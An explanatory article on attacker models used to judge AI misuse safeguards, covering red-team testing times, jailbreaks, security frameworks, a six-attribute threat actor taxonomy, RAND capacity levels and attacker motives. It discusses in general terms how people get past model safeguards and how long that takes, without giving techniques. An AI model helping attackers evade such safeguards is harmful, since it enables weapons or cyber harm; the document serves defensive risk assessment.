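# Modelling the attackers who try to get around AI safeguards

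## What an attacker model is and what it is used for

Companies that develop large AI models add technical measures to stop people from using those models for serious harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. To judge whether these measures are good enough, a company has to make assumptions about the skill, goals and persistence of the people it wants to stop, and about what they will do when they fail. An *attacker model* is an explicit set of such assumptions that analysts use to estimate risk. An *attacker*, or *threat actor*, is any person or group that tries to use an AI model for harm its developer forbids. Computer security analysts have used such models for more than a decade, but applying them to AI misuse is newer and less settled.

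Interpreting a test of a safeguard requires an attacker model. Suppose skilled testers need ten hours to get a forbidden answer out of an AI model. Whether ten hours is a lot depends on who else would try. If everyone who wants that answer gives up after an evening, the safeguard stops nearly all of them. If a few people are ready to work for months, ten hours will barely delay them, and they may well be the most dangerous.

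The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacks the safeguards of leading models with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart, which its testers attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model, but more than seven hours to break the other, which required developing a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The comparison is good evidence that safeguards can improve, but it doesn't measure the level of risk. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the score does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. The times also don't show how many people would put in the seven hours.

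Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start from this gap in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting.) A safeguard test, they write, measures how much time users would need to spend looking for holes, and the developer must then ask whether that effort is enough to dissuade them. Experts can settle this by judgement if getting past the safeguards takes longer than the time an attacker would save by having the answers. Most of the difficulty is with intermediate results. In their worked example, a "misuse attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and ten hours looks small beside that. The comparison is rough, though, because a novice is slower than a paid expert and may need many answers, each of which takes time to get.

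A developer also needs a threshold for how many hours a safeguard should resist attack at a given level of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) treats this threshold as the missing step between testing a safeguard and deciding whether to release a model. Because safeguard test results alone cannot set it, AISI would combine them with tests of what the model can do and with threat modelling, the study of how an attacker could get from intention to actual harm.

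### Safeguards and the terms for testing them

A *misuse safeguard* is a technical measure that stops users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) distinguishes three classes:

- **System safeguards** stop an attacker who already has access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Examples are training the model to refuse and running classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers.
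- **Access safeguards** keep attackers off the system altogether. Identity checks and account bans belong here.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the other measures effective over time. A developer may pay rewards to people who report holes, and patch those holes quickly.

This scheme does not cover measures against theft of the model. A month later, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed "model-level" safeguards, such as safety training, separately from system-level ones, such as real-time monitors. The finer division is useful for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, because AISI considers system, access and maintenance safeguards largely infeasible for them. That leaves only the safeguards the developer built into the model, which users can remove by training it further.

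Each class of safeguard relies on a different assumption about the attacker. A ban seriously hinders someone who cannot easily open another account but barely affects someone who can. Fast patching hinders an attacker whose project needs help every week for months, but one who needs only a single answer may get it before the patch arrives. Safeguards are therefore hard to rank without first specifying the attacker.

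A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* works on nearly any request. By its December 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A *red team* is a group of people paid to play the attacker so that a developer can measure its safeguards. The team estimates the *evasion cost*, which is the time or money an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered. The *persistence distribution* describes how the time attackers are willing to spend on an attempt varies across the population of attackers. Clymer and colleagues call it "willingness to pay", although they measure it in time. A red team cannot estimate this distribution, because its members keep trying for as long as they are paid.

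### What security engineering supplied

The habit of studying the attacker as well as the flaw comes from the defence of computer networks. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), wrote as analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which well-funded intruders were attacking again and again. Anti-virus software and patching dealt with what they called the vulnerability component of risk: find the hole and close it. Against groups that ran campaigns over several years, they argued, defenders had to work on the threat component too, meaning the adversaries themselves, with their capabilities, objectives and limitations. Their tool for this was the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages:

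1. *Reconnaissance*: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. *Weaponization*: the intruder packages malicious code in a form fit to send.
3. *Delivery*: the package reaches the target.
4. *Exploitation*: the code runs on the victim's machine.
5. *Installation*: the intruder gains a lasting foothold there.
6. *Command and control*: the foothold opens a channel back to the intruder.
7. *Actions on objectives*: the intruder does what the operation was for, typically copying data.

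An intruder has to complete every stage, so a block at any one of them stops the attempt. New tools cost money, so intruders reuse old ones, and a defender who studies each failed attempt can make the next one more expensive. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the group sent the same exploit in new packaging by a new route and evaded the detection that had worked in December, but another defence held. By June the defenders had protection at most stages of the chain. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. How much a defence costs the attacker and how a blocked attacker changes course are also concerns in AI safeguard testing.

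The Kill Chain puts the steps of an attack in order, and the Diamond Model describes what happens at each step. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), published through the US Department of Defense, gives every event four corners: an *adversary* uses a *capability* over some *infrastructure* against a *victim*. Analysts rarely know all four at the start. They might have a victim and some malicious code, follow the code to the servers that sent it, and find other victims of the same servers. They link events into threads, and threads into groups, to try to establish whether separate incidents belong to one campaign. Caltagirone and colleagues describe the purpose as moving from countering the activity to countering the adversary.

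MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, catalogues attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve at a given point) and techniques (how they do it), drawn from real incidents. Defenders use it to imitate known attackers, plan red-team exercises and look for gaps, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A sister catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. AI developers have also begun to map the misuse they find on their own services onto ATT&CK.

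Zhang objects that all these frameworks characterise attackers by what they have done. That suits an investigation after an incident, but a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who have not yet acted, and who may be unable to act until the model exists. The objection needs some qualifying, because in the two older papers Hutchins and colleagues want to anticipate future intrusions, and Caltagirone and colleagues list forecasting adversary operations among the uses of their model. But they mainly forecast the behaviour of adversaries who have already left traces and are likely to return. That is a reasonable basis for computer crime, since criminals were breaking into networks long before they had AI, and much of their behaviour will carry over. For an AI-assisted biological attack, there may be hardly any traces to extrapolate from. The problem is worst with open-weight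 models, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if the guess turns out to be wrong.

Another mismatch is that a network's owner can hope to observe most stages of an intrusion, while an AI developer observes an exchange with its model and perhaps nothing of the money, materials or accomplices that the plan also requires. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) separates attacks *on* AI models from attacks that *use* AI models against the rest of the world. Misuse usually involves both, since the attacker gets past the safeguards and then uses the answers elsewhere. Ee and colleagues found that, at the time, ATLAS had limited detail on the risks of the most advanced models, and they recommended catalogues that would combine real-world evidence with what research suggests is possible. Such catalogues would depend less on past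 incidents, but they would still list methods without estimating how many people would try each one or when they would give up.

### Capability, uplift and conduct

Much confusion about misuse comes from mixing up three questions. The first is what the model can do. Developers answer it with capability tests, such as a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories that Zhang cites. The main difficulty is *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability, because testers who make too little effort will underestimate the model. These tests involve no assumptions about attackers, except when testers decide how much effort an attacker would make.

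Researchers separately measure what an attacker could do with the model, usually as *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, that is due to the AI model. They estimate it by giving one group of people a model and a comparison group only the internet. In one study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for a procedure with viruses. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, but a feasible written plan is still some way from a weapon. The figure also applies only to the people who took part and the time they had. Experts might gain less, or gain something different.

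An attacker model also covers what attackers will actually do, including how many there are, whether they turn to AI at all, which AI model they choose and how long they stay with it. Laboratory trials can't settle this, because the volunteers attempt the task only because somebody asked them to. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that surveys experts on threats for some of the inputs to its risk estimate. This is a practical approach, but it reflects how little direct observation there is. The estimate depends heavily on attackers' behavior. A very capable model with weak safeguards adds little harm if nobody who wants to misuse it has the patience to carry out a plan, and it could add less than a less capable model that thousands of people try to misuse.

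Developers' own policies often leave the attacker vague. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the published safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. The company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. Several developers also promise realistic tests, but Zhang convincingly objects that a test can only be realistic relative to some attacker, so nobody can check the promise if the policy does not specify one.

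AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) includes, under safeguard analysis, the aim of identifying high-risk attack pathways through "risk modelling for different attacker archetypes", or typical kinds of attacker. AISI also plans to study how people's background, training and collaboration affect their ability to jailbreak models, and to develop frameworks for relating test results to real-world risk. It does not publish the full scope of this work because it is sensitive. Its public advice to developers sets out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards. In the first step, AISI recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they are making.

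### The parts of an attacker model

A full attacker model covers resources, motive, behaviour, persistence and reactions. Resources include skill, knowledge, money, time and organisation. An *attacker profile* describes one kind of attacker by rating several such attributes. Motive is what the attacker wants, which affects which targets they choose and what risks they will accept. Behaviour is what the attacker does with the AI model, from asking a single question to working for months across many accounts. Persistence is how long the attacker keeps trying before giving up. Reactions are what the attacker does after a refusal or a ban, including *displacement*, which means moving to another AI model, method or target. To estimate risk numerically, an analyst also has to estimate how many attackers of each kind there are.

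These assumptions affect how a developer tests its safeguards. The example in Clymer and colleagues' paper assumes a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer in the example therefore recruits a red team with at least those means, and treats account bans as a serious obstacle because identity checks would make it hard for the novice to return. Most of this reasoning fails if the attacker is a state weapons programme. A ban would be a minor nuisance to such a programme, and it could assign staff to work on the safeguards full-time, so seven hours of expert work would take one employee less than a working day.

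## Describing attackers by skill, money, time and organisation

Most of the attackers who worry developers fall between a lone novice and a state weapons programme, and they differ in ways that a word like "skilled" doesn't capture. One may know a great deal of biology but have no money, while another may have money and programming skill but want results within the week. Zhang has proposed a vocabulary for these differences, with six attributes and a fixed set of levels, or tiers, for each.

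Zhang submitted the proposal in June 2026 as the capstone project of a master's degree in global affairs at Tsinghua University, then released a lightly edited version online. The tiers come from published research on terrorism, weapons and computer crime. Zhang did not test whether two analysts, given the same description of an attacker, would choose the same tiers.

### The six attributes

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
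|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: technical sophistication (skill with AI systems) | Basic: prompts models through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: changes a model's parameters directly | Pioneer: extends what the field thinks possible |
| P: prior domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field, without AI) | Uninformed: knows nothing relevant | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out the work and solves problems alone | Authoritative: has mastered the field and innovates in it |
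| C: organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who share all the work | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leadership | Specialized: 12–30 people with defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people under central command | Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individuals |
| I: operational infrastructure (assets already to hand) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | Dedicated: purpose-built assets under the attacker's own control | Extensive: large, lasting facilities | (no fifth tier) |
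| F: financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| T: time horizon, including preparation | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

A full profile gives one tier for each attribute, or a range where the analyst is unsure.

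The scheme's most useful feature is that it separates skill with AI from knowledge of the harmful field. An experienced hacker who only types questions into a chat window would be S1 and P5, and a machine-learning engineer who knows no biology would be S4 and P1. The engineer could retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, while the hacker would have to get past whatever safeguards the service has. But the scheme has a serious gap for judging safeguards, because the S tiers describe how someone uses a model and not how good they are at jailbreaking it. A skilled jailbreaker who works entirely through a public website would still be S1, the same as somebody who gives up at the first refusal.

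For domain knowledge, Zhang relies on studies of how people acquire skill, especially the idea of tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody can fully write down. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) treats the lack of tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. The book distinguishes novices, who have only a general education; sub-experts, who know the theory of a discipline but have never worked on weapons; and experts, who have both theory and practice. The distinction matters for AI because a model can supply written knowledge more easily than hands-on skill.

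The organisational tiers follow a 2012 study by Kilberg of 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database. Each tier adds one property to the tier below: first a leader, then defined roles, then central command, and then knowledge that the group keeps when it loses members. Zhang also gives each tier a headcount, which works less well for people who meet online, because a forum where 200 strangers swap jailbreaks has as many people as an institution but is organised like a crowd.

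Infrastructure covers what attackers already have, and finance covers what they could still buy. I2 and I3 differ in whether attackers control the infrastructure they use, a distinction Zhang takes from the Diamond Model. Someone who borrows a laboratory or works through another firm's servers can lose access when the owner objects.

### The evidence for the money and time tiers

Zhang set the financial tiers by looking for natural groupings in what attackers have spent, then checking them against current prices for computing, malware and laboratory equipment. The main source is a Norwegian study, *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), which examined 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. The cells relied most commonly on members' salaries and savings, and half financed themselves entirely. According to FFI, the defence research institute that published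 the study, three quarters of the plots probably cost less than $10,000. Nearly all the plots fall into the two lowest tiers.

The upper tiers depend on a few famous cases. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them near the top of F3. The ransomware gang Conti is an example of F4. Zhang's example of F5 is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in 1995 and spent about $69 million on its programme to make it. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary, and the caution is justified because these figures measure different things. The September 11 figure covers one operation, the Conti figure a year's spending on salaries, tools and services, and the Aum figure a whole weapons programme.

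A more basic problem is that all these figures show what attackers spent, while the attribute is meant to show what they could have spent. A cell that carried out a $5,000 plot had at least $5,000, but it may have had much more.

One of the two sources for the time tiers is the American Terrorism Study. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) explains that this database is compiled mainly from the US court records of people indicted for terrorism. Of its 1,360 cases, 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those plots took less than a day to plan, 20% took under ten days, and 98% were over within three years. Zhang divides them into quarters: up to 20 days, 21 to 95 days, 96 to 285 days, and 286 days or more. Zhang writes that the middle half of the plots took from 20 to about 95 days, but by these quarters the upper limit is 285 days, which makes terrorists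 look more patient. About half of the plots took over three months, and at least a quarter belong in the open-ended top tier, where a seven-month plot and a three-year programme get the same code.

For computer crime, Zhang uses figures on *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices, from the 2026 edition of a yearly report by the security firm Mandiant. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, 20% lasted 8 to 30 days, 27% lasted from a month to six months, and about 12% lasted longer. Dwell time is a poor measure of an attacker's time horizon because it leaves out preparation and depends on the defenders as much as on the intruder. A group that prepares for months and is caught on its third day inside the network has a dwell time of three days. Ransom demands also end dwell time, because they reveal the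 intrusion.

Zhang acknowledges that the court records cover preparation and the Mandiant figures cover the intrusion itself, and uses both only as rough proxies. Neither measures how long an attacker will keep trying to get past an AI model's refusals. Someone with a six-month plan may spend one evening trying to get past them and then go back to textbooks, so a long time horizon does not necessarily mean high persistence.

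### Two "moderately capable" attackers

One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with the profile [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued their aim for several months. Zhang expects a model to be of little use to them as a source of facts, because they already know the subject. It could help more with planning the work and sorting out practical obstacles.

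The other example is a criminal group of five, with the profile [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. They want a payoff within a week. They have between $50,000 and $1 million and can buy attack tools on the market, but they know little about their targets. A model would help them most by researching the target and explaining its weaknesses.

The researcher's tier numbers add up to 13 and the group's to 15, out of a possible 29. These sums mean very little, since a step up in money isn't equivalent to a step up in knowledge, but they show how both could be labelled "moderately capable". That label would mislead anyone designing safeguards. Three extra days of work would take up nearly half of the group's week but very little of the researcher's months. A monitor that looks for basic microbiology questions might never flag the researcher, who doesn't need to ask them. Zhang would also give testers different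 tasks for the two cases.

The codes don't always match the descriptions. Zhang writes that the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits S1, but codes the researcher as S2. Zhang describes the criminals' fluency with AI as "intermediate" but codes them as S3, the Advanced tier. The criminals are also coded as I3, which is for assets that attackers control themselves, although they rent their infrastructure. Commercially available computing belongs in I1, and assets that an intermediary controls belong in I2.

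These slips are small, but they change which safeguards matter. At S1 the researcher depends on a company's service, and the company can monitor the conversation and close the account. At S2 they could run an open-weight model on their own machine, where the developer can't monitor them. If the designer of the tiers applies them inconsistently, other analysts probably will too, so a profile should always come with a written description.

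### Choosing among 12,500 combinations

The tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 combinations, far more than any developer could test. Zhang suggests using ranges, and varying one attribute at a time to find cases that a broad label would miss. This helps an analyst explore the possibilities, but it does not determine which profiles are worth testing.

A developer can choose which attackers to model by starting from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes threat modelling that begins with the most severe outcomes. Analysts then write scenarios that specify the attacker and the steps of the attack, and look for the steps where AI would help most. Comparing each scenario with the tiers rules out many profiles, either because the attacker would fail even with the model or because they could succeed without it.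 The developer can then concentrate on attackers for whom the model could decide the outcome, and especially on the kinds likely to exist in some number.

Because the tiers are ordered, a safeguard that holds against one profile should also hold against every profile that is no higher on any attribute, so the developer only needs to test against the strongest profiles. But many pairs of profiles cannot be ranked this way. For example, Zhang's researcher is higher on knowledge and time, while the criminal group is higher on the other four attributes. A composite with the higher tier of each, [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4], would cover both, but it covers 648 combinations, compared with 248 for the two original profiles together. A developer that tested against the composite would be preparing for 400 combinations it had not meant to defend against, and its safeguards might become stricter for ordinary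 users than necessary.

This shortcut also assumes that more skill, money, time or organisation makes an attacker harder to stop, which is doubtful for organisation. Smith and colleagues hypothesised that the more people take part in a terrorist plot, the more likely the police are to detect it and step in. If the same is true of AI misuse, a safeguard that catches a group of twelve could still miss someone working alone.

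### Single scales of capacity and skill

RAND, an American research organisation, took the opposite approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how to prevent the theft of a model's parameters. It recognises that attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and access to the target, and deliberately combines all of these into five levels of "operational capacity":

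| Level | Title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment for attacks |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
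| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. RAND wanted a scale that companies could match with five levels of security, and a single ranking makes that easy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definitions to the theft of research know-how.

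The drawback of this simplicity is clearest at OC3, where ten professional criminals share a level with one disgruntled employee. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. That is a reasonable basis for a security budget, but it doesn't help much in predicting what either would do. For some methods, an attacker's level makes little difference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats that work through people, especially through weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible from OC1 to OC5.

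A scale written for theft is also a bad fit for misuse. The graduate researcher has under $1,000 and no expertise in breaking into networks, so they would be at OC1 with the hobbyist hackers. That is a fair rating of their ability to steal a model, but they could be among the most worrying people on the list when the concern is misusing one to make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety policy that the people likely to gain most from AI help with such weapons are unlikely to threaten theft at the level of an OC3 group.

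RAND warns that analysts often estimate the difficulty of an attack by its cost, even though a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for very little money. A state team with a small budget for one operation may therefore be far more capable than a newcomer with ten times as much. This problem also affects Zhang's scheme, which partly deals with it by rating infrastructure separately, provided that analysts count old tools as infrastructure.

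Zhang adapted the S tiers from STIX, a standard format security teams use to share information about threats. OASIS (2025), the standards body behind it, defines seven levels of skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Attackers at the minimal level run well-known scripts that other people wrote. Advanced attackers write their own tools for known weaknesses, and experts also attack weaknesses that are not yet known.

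OASIS keeps this scale of skill separate from resources because a brilliant attacker may have very few and an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. But its descriptions of the two highest levels include resources. Innovators are typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and strategic attackers are states that can tamper with products before they reach the customer. These descriptions may be accurate, since few people can do such work alone, but they make the top of the scale a measure of organisation rather than skill.

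### How developers describe attackers

AI developers' safety policies describe attackers much less exactly than any of these schemes. In Zhang's April 2026 survey, the undergraduate in Magic's policy came closest to a full profile, with three months and $1 million of computing power. That attacker would be roughly P3 and T4, on the border between F3 and F4, but the policy doesn't specify infrastructure or skill with AI. No other developer in the survey put a figure on an attacker's money or time.

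Several policies do distinguish between kinds of attacker. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers both states and other groups, and separates high-skill from low-skill attackers in its scenarios. The wording that Zhang collected from seven of the developers varies widely:

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level understanding of such attacks |
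| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | No attacker described |
| G42 | Someone "with only introductory biology experience" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to a well-resourced, high-skilled group | A comparison with expert teams who work for a month or more |
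| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a science education, and an expert at PhD level | From a "low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and experts | "professional hackers" |

Somebody with a science degree has a "basic" background under Anthropic's policy but is "medium-skilled" under Microsoft's. If both companies reported that their models gave no significant help to low-skilled attackers, they might mean different people. Most of the descriptions that Zhang collected concern education or resources in general, and none specifies what equipment or facilities an attacker already has.

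Important decisions depend on these descriptions of attackers. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That phrase could describe a programme with $5 million or one with $500 million, and outsiders would judge the admission very differently in each case.

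Policies on cyberattacks have another bias, towards low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks concentrate on such attackers gaining new abilities, and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced groups, even though those groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft's framework is an exception because it includes a "well-resourced and expert actor". Most of the frameworks also have a threshold for AI that can carry out attacks with little or no human help. With such AI, the attacker's skill hardly matters, but money still may. Zhang cites AISI tests in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they were allowed more computation.

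Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, but major developers of these models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no description of attackers, according to Zhang.

As a remedy, Zhang proposes that each developer use all six attributes to describe, in its safety policy, the attackers it is defending against, and explain in the report on each new model how the tests took account of them. An independent body would check both documents and keep a public register. This follows the practice in medicine and economics, where researchers register a trial's plan before they know the results. Describing the attackers before testing is the most valuable part of the idea, because a developer that chooses them after seeing the results can always pick ones the safeguards stop.

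### Linked attributes and missing motives

Zhang rates each attribute independently, so any tier can go with any other, but in real groups the attributes tend to be correlated. Levitt (2017) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the September 11 attacks cost about $500,000 at the time and took years to plan, whereas lone offenders and small groups can strike quickly with minimal money and preparation. The University of Arkansas' *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* similarly reports that international terrorists tended to prepare for more than six months, involved more people than environmental terrorists, and carried out three times as many preparatory activities.

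Correlations between attackers' resources affect estimates of how many attackers fit a profile. Suppose that one attacker in ten has more than $1 million and one in ten has more than six months. Multiplying the two figures gives one attacker in a hundred with both, which is correct if money and time are unrelated. But if mostly the same attackers have both, the share is close to one in ten, and multiplying underestimates the number of these most capable attackers about tenfold.

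That is a reason to collect data on how the attributes combine, not to go back to a single ladder. Smith and colleagues describe an American environmental group known as "the family", which had more than twenty participants yet very short planning cycles, because its incendiary devices were simple. An analyst who inferred the group's planning time from its size would have greatly overestimated it.

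None of the six attributes covers motive. Zhang's descriptions do mention that the researcher is ideologically committed and the criminals want money, but without that detail the researcher's profile would also fit many harmless doctoral students. STIX has a place for motive, since OASIS defines several of its attacker types, such as the activist and the notoriety-seeking "sensationalist", partly by what they want. Motive may also help predict the attributes that Zhang does record. In an exploratory analysis of US terrorism incidents, Smith and colleagues found that half of the acquisitions of weapons and explosives for environmental attacks took place in the last 12 days before the incident, compared with the last 113 days for attacks inspired by al-Qaeda.

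## What attackers want and how motive shapes their behaviour

Attackers with the same skill, money and time may behave very differently towards an AI model if their motives differ. Motive affects how long they persist, how much they fear detection, how many requests they make, what they will spend and whether they share their methods. For example, someone who wants to impress friends will probably stop after doing so, while someone stealing documents for a government may continue until the government has what it wants.

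### Vocabularies for motive

Besides its scale of skill, STIX includes a standard list of motives. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines ten:

- *accidental*: causing harm without meaning to
- *coercion*: acting for somebody else out of fear
- *dominance*: forcing a target into submission
- *ideology*: acting on moral, political or similar beliefs
- *notoriety*: seeking prestige or fame
- *organizational-gain*: seeking an advantage over a competitor
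- *personal-gain*: seeking money for oneself
- *personal-satisfaction*: seeking amusement, thrills or an answer to one's curiosity
- *revenge*: avenging a perceived wrong
- *unpredictable*: acting with no identifiable purpose

OASIS records motive because it "shapes the intensity and the persistence of an attack". For example, a vandal who wants notoriety may attack intensely and then lose interest. *Attack Motivation*, a copy of the same passage from STIX 2.0, credits the scheme to a 2015 paper from the chip maker Intel and contrasts the vandal with a nationalist spy who may work quietly for years. Both examples are plausible, but they only illustrate the effect of motive and don't measure it.

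Other vocabularies divide motives differently. STIX's older *MotivationVocab 1.1* had eight kinds of ideology but no entry for curiosity. VERIS, another scheme for describing security incidents, has separate entries for "fun" and "espionage", according to a summary that Maroney posted to an OASIS mailing list. The current STIX list has no entry for espionage, so an analyst has to decide whether a spy acts from ideology, dominance or organizational gain, even though the spy may mainly want to keep a job.

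The table below matches the STIX terms to the main aims of people who misuse AI models. The other entries are what one would expect from each motive, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Aim | Closest STIX terms | Persistence | Fear of detection | Requests | Spending | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or status | personal-satisfaction, notoriety | Hours, or longer if the puzzle stays interesting | Low | Varied, often playful | Little | Shared openly |
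| Profit | personal-gain | Until another target pays better | Moderate | Many | Up to the expected return | Basic ones shared, the best kept private |
| State espionage or influence | ideology, dominance, organizational-gain | Months or years | High towards victims, less clear towards AI developers | Many | High, at the state's expense | Secret |
| Violent extremism | ideology, revenge, notoriety | From hours to years | High until the attack | Few | Usually low | Shared with sympathisers, if at all |
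| Harassment or sexual exploitation | revenge, dominance, personal-satisfaction | Long, if fixed on one victim | Very high for sexual exploitation | Many, if the output is itself the harm | Usually low | Shared in closed groups, if at all |
| Sale of illicit access | personal-gain | As long as customers pay | High, although sellers must advertise | Very many, from customers | Up to the expected revenue | Secret |

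Most of the generative AI misuse publicly known by 2024 needed little technical skill. People faked human likenesses and evidence, usually to sway public opinion, commit fraud or make money. The more recent cases below are much more elaborate, but developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are notable and novel, not typical.

### Curiosity and status

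People who probe AI models for fun don't want to do harm, so they aren't attackers in the strict sense. They still matter to an attacker model because they make many of the same requests as attackers and publish what works.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports on interviews with 28 people who tried to get around AI safeguards, held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the technology might do and wanted to expose its weaknesses. Some had professional reasons, including one who hoped to be hired for it. Many mentioned recognition from others, and one participant's joke request to ChatGPT reached 100,000 people on Twitter.

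Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break, like the stronger of the two that AISI compared, would outlast most of these attempts. But the interviews took place when models were easy to break, so people may have spent so little time partly because they didn't need more.

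Difficulty may also attract attackers who enjoy the puzzle. Suppose an attacker expects another hour of work to succeed with probability *p*, values success at *V*, and loses *c* by spending the hour. Continuing makes sense if *pV* is greater than *c*. Better safeguards lower *p*. For a criminal, *c* includes whatever the hour could have earned elsewhere, so he may soon be better off quitting if *p* falls. For somebody who enjoys the puzzle, *c* may be zero or negative, and *V* may rise as *p* falls, because a harder jailbreak brings more prestige.

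One of STIX's levels of attacker resources is the "contest", which OASIS describes as a short-lived interaction in which people may compete to break into a target first. Participants in Inie and colleagues' study played similar games. They tried to get a model to provide a drug recipe, suggest crimes or describe tax evasion, and one challenged friends and family to join in.

They also shared their methods freely on social media and in chat groups, which makes them unusually easy to study. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study attacks on language models. A common reason for starting was seeing users get around safeguards and post the conversations online, and one team collected forum discussions as data. This openness biases the evidence. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in public discussions, and they acknowledge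 that participants would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. We can therefore learn little from their sample about people who find a jailbreak and keep it to themselves.

### Profit and the sale of access

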